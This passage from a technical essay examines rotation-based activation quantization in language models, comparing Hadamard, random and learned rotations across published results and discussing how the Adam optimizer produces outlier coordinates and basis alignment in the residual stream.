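Ordinary tokens offer no such advantage. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) reports the ratio of the largest entry to the root-mean-square entry at the inputs of the weight matrices in five recent models, excluding the first token. Average ratios across these inputs ranged from 7.5 to 47.2 without rotation and from 3.5 to 3.9 after a full-width Hadamard rotation. Gaussian vectors of the same widths have ratios of 3.6 to 4.0, so a Hadamard rotation does about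 what a random orthogonal one would for these tokens. The measured squared error was 2.1 to 2.6% of the squared length, in line with the calculation above.

This may also explain why random orthogonal rotations vary so much. Differences between draws average out over thousands of ordinary tokens, but massive activations point in nearly the same direction on every token that has them and stay almost constant through most layers. A draw that spreads this direction unevenly therefore causes larger errors throughout the model. Over 100 draws, the largest of 4,096 Gaussian entries should range from about 3.3 to 4.7 standard deviations, so the squared error for such a token would vary by a factor of about two. With a Hadamard rotation, the sizes of the rotated entries do not depend on the random signs when only one or two entries are large. The remaining spread of 6 points must have other causes,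 such as rounding errors in the weights and in ordinary tokens.

These few tokens probably have such a large effect because many attention heads give the first token a large share of their attention weight. An error in that token's key or value then reaches nearly every later token.

Hadamard rotations also have an advantage at the input of the down-projection. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized only this input in Qwen3-4B. Perplexity rose from 7.35 to 7.8 with a Hadamard rotation and to 8.2 with a random orthogonal one. The ratio of the largest entry to a typical one was 3.85 with the Hadamard rotation and 4.01 with the random one. That difference should change the squared error by only about 8%, which seems too little to nearly double the increase in perplexity. The ratios are averages that leave out the first token, so a few extreme tokens may be responsible here too.

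Random orthogonal rotations are a weak baseline for most practical purposes. Quantizing Llama 3 8B with a Hadamard rotation raises its perplexity by 2.06, from 6.14 to 8.20. Keeping the massive-activation tokens at 16 bits removes only 0.38 of this increase. The remaining 1.68 comes from ordinary tokens, the weights and the cache, and a learned rotation has to improve on a Hadamard rotation that already handles the most sensitive tokens fairly well.

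### How much learning adds

Liu and colleagues compared learned R1 and R2 with random Hadamard ones at W4A4KV16, using Hadamard matrices for R3 and R4 in both cases. The table shows average accuracy in percent on eight sets of common-sense questions.

| Model | Original | Random Hadamard | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 71.0 | 52.7 | 68.4 |

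For the two Llama models, learning the rotation removed 30 to 40% of the accuracy loss that remained with a random rotation. For Mistral 7B it removed 86%, a gain of 15.7 points. The paper's claim of improvements of up to 16.2 points also comes from Mistral 7B, with a 4-bit cache.

The Mistral gain is probably not typical and may not be real. Adding the online rotations R3 and R4 to random Hadamard R1 and R2 raised accuracy by 9.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 14.7 for Llama 3 8B, but only 1.3 for Mistral. Mistral's two scores with random rotations, 52.7 at W4A4KV16 and 52.4 at W4A4KV4, also match the scores the paper lists for learned rotations without R3 and R4, so they may have been copied from the wrong row.

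*DFRot* found no such collapse when it tested Mistral-7B-v0.3 on MMLU exam questions at W4A4KV16. The original model scored 59.1%, while the quantized model scored 52.8% with a random Hadamard rotation and 53.4% with DFRot's refined rotation. This is not a direct replication of the SpinQuant experiment, because the questions differ and the model version probably does too. Still, a rotation that lowered Mistral's score by 18 points on common-sense questions would be unlikely to lower it by only 6 on MMLU.

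The gain from learning also depends on how one rounds the weights. Liu and colleagues compared QuaRot's random rotations with SpinQuant at W4A4KV16, using both round-to-nearest and GPTQ:

| Model and weight rounding | QuaRot | SpinQuant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, RTN | 59.5 | 64.6 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, GPTQ | 63.8 | 65.8 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, RTN | 41.5 | 70.1 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3 70B, GPTQ | 65.4 | 69.5 | 4.1 |

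GPTQ shrinks the gain from learning the rotation by more than half for the 8B model and by 86% for the 70B model. So with round-to-nearest, much of the gain comes from correcting weight errors that a better rounding method also corrects. In tests by Makni and colleagues, GPTAQ likewise removed most of the advantage of learned rotations on Llama 3.1 405B. Oddly, the table shows that the 70B model with learned rotations did slightly better with round-to-nearest than with GPTQ, and its perplexity was also lower, at 4.1 compared with 5.5.

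An independent comparison in *ConQuR* used the same calibration text and GPTQ for every method. It reports average accuracy on nine question sets at W4A4KV4:

| Model | Original | QuaRot | SpinQuant | DartQuant | ConQuR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 61.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 57.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 64.3 | 62.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4 | 55.8 | 55.4 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
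| Llama 3 8B | 66.0 | 60.8 | 61.0 | 61.2 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.7 | 57.6 | 65.5 | 67.6 | 68.1 |

With GPTQ, learned rotations have a small advantage over QuaRot on the four smaller models. None in the table beats it by as much as one point, and SpinQuant falls slightly behind it on two of the models. Perplexity improves more consistently. On LLaMA-2 7B, average perplexity over WikiText-2, Penn Treebank and C4 was 21.08 with QuaRot, 20.69 with SpinQuant and 18.64 with ConQuR.

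Llama 3 70B is the clear exception, with gains of 8 to 10.5 points. But the size of the gain depends on which paper's random baseline is used. With random rotations and GPTQ at W4A4KV4, this model kept 79% of its original accuracy in the *ConQuR* experiments, 87% in those of Liu and colleagues and 93% in those of *DFRot*. The question sets differ, but so does perplexity on WikiText-2, and by just as much, at 20.2 for Liu and colleagues and 6.02 for *DFRot*. Settings for rounding and clipping probably explain some of this. Different random draws may also contribute, since most comparisons use only one.

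*DFRot* also lists results in which SpinQuant does worse than random rotations on this model, with 66.3% accuracy compared with 68.3% for QuaRot. The SpinQuant figures come from the OSTQuant paper and the QuaRot figures from *DFRot*'s own runs, so the comparison mixes two experimental setups. When one group ran both methods with GPTQ, the learned rotation did much better.

### What learning can improve

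A random rotation is chosen without using the data. Whatever the activation vectors look like, it makes most of them approximately Gaussian, with a largest entry almost four times the typical one. The ideal ratio is 1, but no single rotation can reach it for every token. Learning the rotation can bring the vectors closer to this ideal, reduce the error on the tokens where it does the most damage, or move the remaining error into directions that affect the model's predictions less. These effects can occur together, and most experiments do not separate them.

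A Hadamard rotation turns any vector along a single coordinate axis into one whose entries all have the same magnitude, which is why it suits massive activations. But activations can also be large along other directions, and a learned rotation can spread those out evenly too.

Learning a rotation can help a lot only when a few directions hold much of the tokens' squared length. Suppose half of each token's squared length lies along one shared direction and the rest is spread evenly over all others. After a random orthogonal rotation, the largest of 4,096 entries is about 3.8 times the typical one. If the rotation instead turns the shared direction into entries of equal size, that part adds or subtracts about 0.71 times the typical entry in every coordinate. The other half is still roughly Gaussian, so the largest entry falls to about 3.3 times the typical one, and the squared rounding error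 falls by roughly a quarter. If the shared direction holds only a tenth of the squared length, this kind of rotation reduces the error by just 3%.

*DartQuant* and *ConQuR* support this explanation, because both adjust the shape of the activations without using the model's predictions. *ConQuR* scales every vector to the same length and gives it the same weight, so rare tokens contribute almost nothing to its objective. It still lowered average perplexity on Llama 3 8B from 11.31 to 10.81. *ReSpinQuant* found that trained rotations stay close to their Hadamard starting point, which also fits, since a rotation that only had to accommodate a few heavy directions would not need to change much. These results do not prove the explanation, and the gain may be small because Hadamard rotations already handle the heaviest directions well.

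*DFRot* learns a rotation that gives extra weight to the rare tokens with massive activations. On Llama 3 8B at W4A4KV4, it reached a perplexity of 7.91, compared with 8.20 for a random Hadamard rotation and 7.82 when those tokens stayed at 16 bits. DFRot therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement that came from keeping them at 16 bits. The extra weight matters, because DFRot lost accuracy on LLaMA-2 13B when it used equal weights. The choice of calibration sample made little difference, with perplexity at W4A4KV16 ranging from 7.74 to 7.79 across five samples.

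Protecting these tokens can't explain all of SpinQuant's gain. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SpinQuant lowered the perplexity of Llama 3 8B from 8.0 to 7.3 with GPTQ at W4A4KV4. This 0.7 improvement is almost twice the 0.38 that *DFRot* obtained by keeping massive-activation tokens at 16 bits. The setups are not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that SpinQuant also reduces the damage from ordinary tokens or adapts to the text it trains on.

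Two rounding errors of the same total size can do very different amounts of damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu replaced the rounding error of a rotated Llama 3.2 3B with Gaussian noise of the same power. Perplexity was almost the same, at 8.94 with the noise and 8.84 with the real error. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model had to answer trivia questions from memory, fell by 36 points with the noise and by only 12 with the real error. When they kept the size of every error and randomized only its sign, the damage was about the same as from the real error. The damage evidently depends on how the error is distributed over the coordinates as well as on its total size.

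A rotation trained on the model's loss could in principle exploit such differences. In this experiment, however, the next-token loss barely distinguished the two kinds of error, so training on it would do little to steer the rotation toward the less harmful one. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that perplexity ranked quantized versions of a model correctly in 33 of 34 pairs but understated how much knowledge they lost. At the best clipping settings, perplexity rose by 6 to 16% while accuracy on closed-book questions fell by 10 to 23%.

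Comparisons between methods also show no clear benefit from using the loss. SpinQuant had the lowest WikiText-2 perplexity for all five models in the tests by Makni and colleagues, but it was trained on WikiText-2. In the *ConQuR* comparison, which covers more text collections and question sets, two methods that don't use the loss matched or beat SpinQuant on most models.

SpinQuant's advantage in perplexity probably comes partly from adapting to its training text. In the W4A16 experiment at the start of this section, a learned rotation brought LLaMA-2 7B's perplexity on WikiText-2 back to 5.5, which matches the original model's to one decimal place. If the rotation had repaired nearly all the damage, accuracy should have recovered too, but it stayed more than two points below the original model's. The experiment by Shao and colleagues is an even clearer example, because a model with a rotation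 calibrated on Penn Treebank predicted that text better than the original model did.

One could separate the explanations by keeping the massive-activation tokens at 16 bits and comparing random, shape-based and loss-based rotations on text unlike the calibration data. Any advantage the learned rotations still had over random ones would have to come from ordinary tokens, and any difference between the shape-based and loss-based rotations would measure what the loss adds.

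### When a learned rotation does worse

A learned rotation is at best optimal for the objective it was trained on. If that objective differs from what determines the error in use, the learned rotation can be worse than a random one.

Rotations learned with 4-bit weights partly adapt to errors that GPTQ would correct anyway. For LLaMA-2 7B at W4A4KV16, SpinQuant reports 61.0% accuracy with such rotations and 64.1% with rotations learned while the weights stayed at 16 bits. With a 4-bit cache, the rotations learned with 4-bit weights gave a perplexity of 6.8, worse than the 6.10 that Ashkboos and colleagues reported for random Hadamard rotations with GPTQ.

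DFRot did not always improve on random rotations either, although the paper describes its gains on question sets as consistent. In its table for W4A4KV4, refining the rotation for LLaMA-2 70B raised perplexity from 3.92 to 4.02 and lowered average accuracy from 70.0% to 68.8%. Refinement may have had little room to help, since random Hadamard rotations already worked well on this model. DFRot also minimizes squared rounding error with extra weight on a few tokens, which only approximates the effect of quantization on the model's performance.

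The mismatch is easier to see for queries and keys. Their rotation, R3, comes after rotary encoding, so it can mix all 128 coordinates of a head. In *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether rotating only within the pairs of coordinates that rotary encoding turns together works better. For each pair, they calculated the angle that equalizes the two coordinates' variances, which also minimizes the larger variance. They then replaced the usual Hadamard rotation across the whole head with these pairwise rotations and changed nothing else.

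Perplexity at W4A4KV4 rose for all four models they tested:

| Model | Increase over the full-head Hadamard rotation | Same, with angles estimated from keys only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.33 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The first column uses a simplified estimate of the best angles, but missing the optimum doesn't explain the result. For Llama 3.2 3B, Wang and colleagues also calculated angles that account for the rotary encoding at every position, and verified that these minimized their objective. Perplexity with these angles was 0.54 above the Hadamard baseline, more than the 0.46 increase from leaving out R3 altogether.

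Variance is an average over many tokens, while the quantizer sets its step from the smallest and largest entries of each token. Suppose four tokens have the values (4, 0), (0, 4), (−4, 0) and (0, −4) in one pair of coordinates. Both coordinates have the same variance after any rotation, so the variance objective is the same at every angle. But a 45-degree rotation is better for the quantizer because it lowers the largest absolute value in every token from 4 to 2.83.

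A rotation within pairs can also shrink a single outlier by at most a factor of √2, compared with about 11 for a Hadamard rotation of 128 coordinates. To test the effect of this limit, Wang and colleagues applied Hadamard rotations to groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 128 coordinates. The range of the keys, their rounding error and the loss in perplexity all fell as the groups grew. Estimating the angles from both queries and keys caused further harm, because only the keys are rounded at this point. The second column of the table shows how much. The optimized angles brought no clear benefit when the pairwise rotation was combined with the full-head Hadamard rotation, which mixes all the coordinates. Perplexity changed by at most 0.01 with the angles from the first column and rose by up to 0.05 with those estimated from keys only.

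Training on the final loss does not guarantee success either. *Rotation Symmetry in Vision Quantization* (2026) studied five image classifiers. For the vision transformers among them, rotations learned with the standard classification loss performed worse than random ones. Training the rotations to reproduce the original network's predictions or the output of each of its blocks removed this reversal, though the gain for these transformers was only 0.3 to 0.7 points. Switching to matching predictions raised the accuracy of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, from 18.8% to 67.1%. The paper concludes that the objective matters more than the rotation symmetry.

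One plausible reason is that a class label provides little information per image, so a rotation with many adjustable entries can overfit the labels of a small calibration set. The original network's outputs constrain the rotation more tightly. Language models receive a training signal at every token, which may be why SpinQuant usually works with the ordinary loss.

Even when learning helps, a better fixed rotation elsewhere in the model can help more. Sathyanarayanan and Xu applied SpinQuant-style learned rotations to two Qwen3 models with 4-bit activations and tested them on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, learning lowered perplexity from 10.86 to 10.62. The accuracy loss relative to the original model shrank from 5.9 to 4.7 points on TriviaQA but grew from 3.1 to 3.5 on NQ-Open. The NQ-Open change is four questions in a thousand and could easily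 be chance.

For Qwen3-4B, the input of the down-projection has 9,728 coordinates, a width for which QuaRot's code has no Hadamard matrix. A simple workaround is to rotate it in 19 separate blocks of 512, which leaves some large outliers in place. A Hadamard matrix of the full width does exist, and Sathyanarayanan and Xu built it from matrices of sizes 76 and 128:

| Qwen3-4B, 4-bit activations | Perplexity | Accuracy loss, TriviaQA | Accuracy loss, NQ-Open |
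|---|---|---|---|
| Block rotation of this input | 10.29 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Same, with learned rotations elsewhere | 9.73 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Full-width Hadamard rotation, nothing learned | 8.67 | 6.2 | 5.1 |

Each row uses the best clipping setting for that kind of fixed rotation and a single random seed. Over three seeds, the full-width rotation beat the block rotation on TriviaQA by 4.4 to 6.2 points. Since the seed alone can shift a difference by almost two points, the 2.6-point gain from learning is less certain than the larger gain from the full-width rotation. Ten of 42 popular open models have at least one width that QuaRot's code can't rotate in one piece, although in several of them the block rotation already leaves the values close to Gaussian.

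## What the success of rotation shows about basis alignment

It is tempting to conclude from rotation methods that a transformer's coordinates do not matter. That conclusion mixes up three claims:

- The architecture allows any basis for the residual stream.
- Training nevertheless produces a basis with special structure.
- The trained model needs that special basis in order to work.

Computational invariance proves the claim about the architecture. It also refutes the claim that a model needs its original basis, at least at full precision, because a rotated model works just as well. Elhage and colleagues checked this on a trained model with 200 million weights and a test loss of about 3.02. Random rotations raised the loss slightly on average, but by far less than the loss varied between training runs with different random seeds. A 4-bit model depends on its coordinates only because the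 rounding grid follows the coordinate axes.

Rotation invariance can't show whether training produces a special basis. The proof depends on how the blocks are arranged, not on the values of the weights, so it also applies to networks with random weights, such as the small one that Gong and colleagues rotated. All directions in such a network are statistically alike, and rotation still preserves its output. Evidence about training has to come from something that changes under rotation, such as the rounding error.

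### Why the benefit of rotation is evidence of alignment

If a model had no basis alignment, its coordinates would look like those of a randomly chosen basis, and a random rotation would replace one random basis with another. Some rotations would reduce the rounding error and others would increase it, but the average error would stay the same. Similarly, rotating a model at random a second time brings no further gain on average, because two random orthogonal rotations in a row are equivalent to a single one.

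If random rotations reliably reduce the rounding error, the original coordinates must have been unusual. Similarly, Hadamard rotations would do no better on average than random orthogonal ones in a model without basis alignment. The clear difference that Ashkboos and colleagues found for LLaMA-2 7B seems to come from massive activations, which lie almost exactly along coordinate axes.

Reliable harm from rotation is also evidence of alignment, because rotating random coordinates would make no difference on average. Whether alignment helps or hurts depends on the rounding grid. In *FLAMIA*, rotating keys with outlier channels made attention less accurate in NVFP4, and *LATMiX* (2026) cites two studies in which rotation substantially degraded models quantized in formats that give each small block its own scale.

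When a method uses several rotations, only the rotation of the residual stream, R1, helps show whether training has created a special basis where the architecture does not require one. Part of QuaRot's success, for example, comes from rotating the input of the down-projection, where the activation function already makes the coordinates special.

Direct measurements of the stream avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues found a kurtosis above 200 in many layers of LLaMA-2 7B. If only k of a vector's d coordinates were nonzero, and those k were equal in size, its kurtosis would be d/k, so a value of 200 corresponds to about 20 of the 4,096 coordinates. In a randomly chosen basis, the kurtosis of a single vector would typically be between about 2.9 and 3.1.

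The high kurtosis before rotation is the evidence for basis alignment. The drop to about 3 after a random rotation adds no further evidence, because such a rotation gives any fixed vector a random direction, which leaves its kurtosis near 3 whatever it was before.

### Training with a rotated stream

Elhage and colleagues trained several versions of their model to find what caused the alignment. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the residual stream's 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a test batch of 128 sequences. The average kurtosis was far above 3, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

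One possible cause was LayerNorm, whose average and gains depend on the choice of coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single learned scale. The model reached the same loss, and its activations were at least as heavy-tailed as before.

Another possible explanation for basis alignment was floating-point arithmetic, which loses precision when it adds numbers of very different sizes. A model might avoid this by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks.

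In the "shared rotation" model, all blocks used the same rotation R. If x is the stored stream, each block reads xR, computes an output z and adds zRᵀ to x. The vector y = xR then changes to y + z, exactly as in an ordinary transformer, so the weights receive the same gradients as without the rotation, apart from floating-point errors. The trained model had the same loss as the original. Its stored stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the vectors the blocks worked with had tails as heavy as the original model's. Outliers thus appeared in the blocks' coordinates even though the stream was stored in different coordinates, which is strong evidence against the floating-point explanation.

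In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own random rotation, so no two blocks shared a coordinate system. This model also reached the same loss. The stored stream again had a kurtosis of about 3, and only small tails remained at the inputs of the feed-forward blocks, mostly in early layers. Large outliers seem to develop only when many blocks use the same coordinates.

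This second model is better evidence that transformers don't need basis alignment than a rotated copy of a trained model is. The rotated copy's weights still come from training in a special basis, which may have been necessary to find them. The model with independent rotations never had a shared basis to align with, yet it trained equally well. The experiment covers only one architecture at 200 million weights.

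By elimination, Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam, the optimizer that most language models are trained with, but did not claim to have proved it.

### The function is symmetric, but training may not be

An optimizer can break a symmetry that the model's function has. Suppose W is a writing matrix with gradient G. In the rotated model the matrix is WQ, and its gradient is GQ. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

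WQ − ηGQ = (W − ηG)Q

which is the rotated version of the ordinary step. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) draws the consequence for whole training runs. If two models start as rotated copies of each other and train on the same data in the same order, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) keeps their outputs identical at every step.

Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the root of that weight's average squared gradient. On the first step, every weight therefore moves by the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose two weights that write to the stream have gradients (10, 0.1). Leaving aside the sign and the learning rate, Adam's step is (1, 1). After rotation by the matrix Q from the earlier examples, the gradients are about (7.14, 7.00), and Adam's step is again (1, 1). In the original coordinates, this step is (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction,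 so after one step the model and its rotated copy are no longer rotations of each other.

This also shows why SGD should not produce basis alignment. Models usually start from random Gaussian weights, so a starting model and its rotated copy are equally likely. If training treats both the same way, the trained model and its rotated copy are also equally likely, and the coordinate axes can't be special on average. The per-coordinate gains of normalization make this argument inexact, but Elhage and colleagues also found outliers in models without those gains.

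In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer Language Model Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested the prediction by training a model with 12 million weights on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed at about zero throughout training with SGD. They used such a small model because SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

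Since only the optimizer differed, this is good evidence that Adam causes the alignment in that model. It is less certain that Adam is the whole cause in models a thousand times larger. Caples and Neuhaus also leave open how Adam's updates produce outliers. The symmetry argument shows that Adam can favour the coordinate axes, but not that a few coordinates will grow very large.

Results from OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam introduced in *From Attention to Activation* (2024), support the same conclusion. OrthoAdam rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages, so the averages use a different basis from the weights. This greatly reduced kurtosis and nearly eliminated the outliers. The paper attributes outliers to the running averages of both the gradient and its square. But rotating the gradients rotates their average in the same way, and Caples and Neuhaus saw no outliers with momentum,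 which is such an average. The squared gradients are therefore the more likely cause.

Adam preserves a small part of the rotation symmetry. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. Rotating the coordinates between the two matrices leaves their product unchanged. SGD respects all of these rotations, while Adam respects only those that reorder coordinates and flip signs. The same reasoning applies to the residual stream, because Adam scales each weight's update separately, and this works the same way after coordinates are reordered or their signs are flipped. Which coordinates become outliers is therefore arbitrary, but the alignment of outliers with coordinates is not.

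Other optimizers adapt to the gradients without depending on the coordinates. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) studies a simple model whose weight matrix is a product UVᵀ. Rotating U and V together does not change this product. Gradient descent, momentum, Shampoo, Muon and a version of Adam with one shared scale all preserve this symmetry, but ordinary Adam and RMSProp do not. The difference affects what the model learns, since gradient descent from small initial weights tends toward low-rank solutions and Adam does not.

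Muon is the most useful of these for large models, and its results suggest that good training doesn't require outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared optimizers on models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio of the largest activation to the median one. It also had the highest accuracy at every size except the two smallest, with a lead of about one percentage point at 1.5 billion. But the ratio rose with the learning rate for every optimizer, so coordinate-wise updates are probably not the only source of large values. The ratio can also rise because some tokens have longer vectors than others, and rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

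### Do the coordinates matter for training?

Even if a trained model does not depend on its coordinates, it may be easier to train in some coordinates than in others. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space, while certain structured rotations preserve or even improve its performance. This need not conflict with the results of Elhage and colleagues, whose independent-rotations model performed no worse, because they rotated only the side of each weight matrix that connects to the residual stream. A rotation of the parameter space can also mix weights that belong to different hidden units, whose coordinates are special because the activation function acts on each unit separately.

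Gong and colleagues use rotations to speed up training. Their general update for a weight matrix with gradient G is

ΔW ∝ −R f(RᵀG)

where R is a rotation and f is an ordinary update rule, which may act on each entry separately. The gradient is thus expressed in new coordinates, processed there and rotated back. They show that simplified forms of Muon and two related optimizers follow this formula, with the eigenvectors of GGᵀ as the columns of R. If someone rotates the stream, these eigenvectors rotate with it. RᵀG then stays the same, and the update is simply a rotated version of the original one, even if f acts on single entries.

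Their own method, ARO, chooses R to suit the update rule f. On models with up to 8 billion active weights, it trained 1.3 to 1.35 times as fast as AdamW, the usual version of Adam, and 1.1 to 1.15 times as fast as Muon. So the coordinates in which a model's weights are stored are apparently not the best ones for training, even though Adam does worse in random ones.

The most direct test of the link between alignment and compression would be to quantize two models that differ only in their optimizer. If basis alignment is what makes R1 useful, a random R1 should help the model trained with Adam but, on average, have no effect on the one trained with SGD or Muon. The rotation at the down-projection should still help both, because the activation function gives the hidden units special coordinates in either case. Caples and Neuhaus had a suitable pair of models but compared only their kurtosis.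 At larger sizes Muon would be more practical than SGD, but one would have to apply it to every matrix, including the embedding table and output head. Gong and colleagues note that most users still train those two with Adam-style updates, which could bring back some of the alignment.

### What rotation leaves in place

Besides lengths and angles, a rotation preserves every feature direction in the following sense. If a direction w in the original stream indicates that a text is in French, the direction wQ does so in the rotated stream, because

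(xQ)(wQ)ᵀ = xQQᵀwᵀ = xwᵀ

A probe that measures a feature along some direction therefore works equally well after rotation, provided that one rotates the probe too.

The covariance matrix C becomes QᵀCQ, which has the same eigenvalues. Suppose two coordinates are uncorrelated and have variances of 100 and 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both have a variance of 50.5, and the covariance matrix is

[50.5 49.5; 49.5 50.5]

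Neither coordinate stands out any more, but the two are now almost perfectly correlated. The eigenvalues are still 100 and 1, so the stream still varies just as much along its dominant direction. That direction now lies between the axes, so histograms of individual coordinates don't show it.

Rotating a language model likewise spreads its large directions over many coordinates without removing them. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a method for training models that are easier to quantize, argues that extreme magnitudes are mostly artifacts of the optimizer. Part of its evidence is that outliers disappear after a rotation without any loss of performance, which it takes to mean that the model doesn't need them. But the experiment only shows that the model doesn't need the large value to sit in a single coordinate. The rotated model still contains the long vector, and removing it can be catastrophic,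 as it was with the massive activations in LLaMA-2 7B.

Training experiments are a better way to test whether large values are necessary. Experiments with SGD and OrthoAdam show that models can learn without large single coordinates, but they don't show that these models have no large directions. Low kurtosis doesn't show this either, because a model in which one direction accounts for most of the length of every token's activation vector has a kurtosis near 3 if that direction is random.

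SliceGPT's results suggest that basis alignment is also only partial. After a PCA rotation, SliceGPT could remove the weakest quarter of the directions, but deleting the smallest columns without rotating failed almost immediately. If each coordinate had its own separate role, the least important directions would be coordinates, and the two methods should have worked about equally well. The part of the stream that a model can do without is therefore a subspace that isn't aligned with the coordinates. A few coordinates are special because they carry huge values, but the rest of the stream need not be organized by coordinate. The failed baseline selected columns by the size of their weights, so a better criterion might narrow the gap somewhat.

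### Does a learned rotation find the model's true basis?

SpinQuant learns its rotations entirely from the effects of quantization. Without rounding, all the rotations it considers would give the same output, so it would have nothing to learn. The best rotation therefore depends on the quantization grid. For example, MXFP4 and NVFP4 worked best with rotations of different sizes. This is evidence against the idea that a learned rotation recovers the coordinates in which the model computes, even though training produces a special basis and learned rotations usually beat random ones.

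Most quantizers also work best when features are spread across coordinates, whereas interpretability researchers look for directions that each represent a single feature. Suppose one feature gives the vector (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). These coordinates are ideal for interpretation because each corresponds to one feature. Rotating by 45 degrees minimizes the largest entry by turning the vectors into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). All entries now have the same absolute size, but each coordinate responds to both features.

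In many dimensions, if only a few features were active at a time, a basis that separated the features would make each vector sparse. The vectors would then have high kurtosis, which SpinQuant, DartQuant and ConQuR are designed to avoid. Methods based on activation sparsity favor concentrated vectors, but they select directions by their size and their effect on a layer's output, so these directions also need not correspond to meanings.

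Different training runs apparently arrive at different rotations, which suggests that learning does not recover one true basis. Liu and colleagues found that rotations learned from different random starting points gave almost the same accuracy, and *ReSpinQuant* found that learned rotations stay very close to where they start. Two random Hadamard matrices are far apart, so the rotations learned from them must be far apart too. Many rotations therefore seem to suit the quantizer about equally well. The two findings come from different Llama models, but nothing suggests that either is specific to its model.

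There may be no rotation that gives each feature its own coordinate. A stream with d coordinates has only d mutually perpendicular directions, and models may represent many more features than that by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that some learned features line up with outlier channels, but give no data. If that holds up, the original coordinates would be more informative than the learned ones, at least for those features.

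A learned rotation adapts to the directions that account for much of the activations' length and to the errors that matter most for the calibration text. It can therefore reveal how the activations are distributed, but not what individual directions mean.

### Directions relative to the output

Under rotation invariance, a direction in the stream has no absolute meaning, but it can still be compared with directions defined by the output head. Each token in the vocabulary has a read-out direction, which raises that token's score. These directions rotate with the stream, so the orientation of the rest of the model's activity relative to them doesn't depend on the coordinates.

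Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, studied this in models with 12 layers and 125 million weights. The "axis" in the title is the read-out direction, not a coordinate axis. Oskin found that most of what the blocks write in the first half of the model points away from the read-out, and that the prediction appears only in the last few layers. On average, the model's final prediction first became its top choice at layer 9.2.

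To test whether this matters, Oskin rotated the attention values of trained models toward the read-out by 10 degrees, without adjusting the weights that read them. This raised the loss 64 times as much as random rotations of the same size. For 40-degree rotations the ratio was 16, because random rotations of that size also do serious damage. When each token kept its own value instead of averaging it with those of other tokens, the 10-degree ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin concludes that keeping the values away from the read-out prevents attention from blurring the predictions of different tokens together.

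Guda (2026) made a related intervention on larger models. At each step of generation, it applied a fixed random rotation to the directions along which the stream varied most between prompts, excluding the direction of the predicted token. The text changed after 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 22.9 tokens when the rotation was applied to a random subspace. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a random subspace contains much less of the variation, so rotating it changes the vectors less.

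Neither result conflicts with computational invariance, which requires the weights to rotate with the residual stream. Both experiments rotated part of the activations but left the weights unchanged. They show that a trained model depends on how its activation directions relate to its weights and to the output, but this doesn't mean that it depends on the choice of coordinates.

Oskin also argues that the basis for the intermediate concepts is free. After alignment, two models trained from different random seeds had similar read-outs, but their concept directions were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for random orientations. Quantization methods use a different freedom. Rotating the whole stream would also rotate the read-out, and aligning the two models' read-outs has already removed such a rotation. Rotating only the middle layers of a finished model would require adding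 a matrix on the residual path. Oskin found that training reaches equally good models with different internal orientations, a result that no symmetry of the architecture guarantees.

One can even choose the orientation before training. Oskin drew a random basis and trained with a penalty for correlations between its coordinates in the first six layers. The models also had a fixed rotation halfway through and a penalty that kept the early layers away from the read-out. Seven of eight runs succeeded. Squared correlations were 3 to 28 times smaller in the chosen basis than in the comparison bases. Accuracy on a word-prediction test was unchanged, and perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

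This is further evidence that a model can work in many bases, including ones that the experimenter picks. It is weaker evidence about outliers, because uncorrelated coordinates can still have very different sizes. The experiments also come from a single author and use one small architecture, and training was unusually unreliable. Only five of nine ordinary runs produced a usable model, and Oskin left failed runs out of the averages, so the similar scores compare only successful runs. If the result holds for larger models, developers could train several models in the same basis and compare their internal activity directly, which post-training rotations for quantization are not designed to allow.
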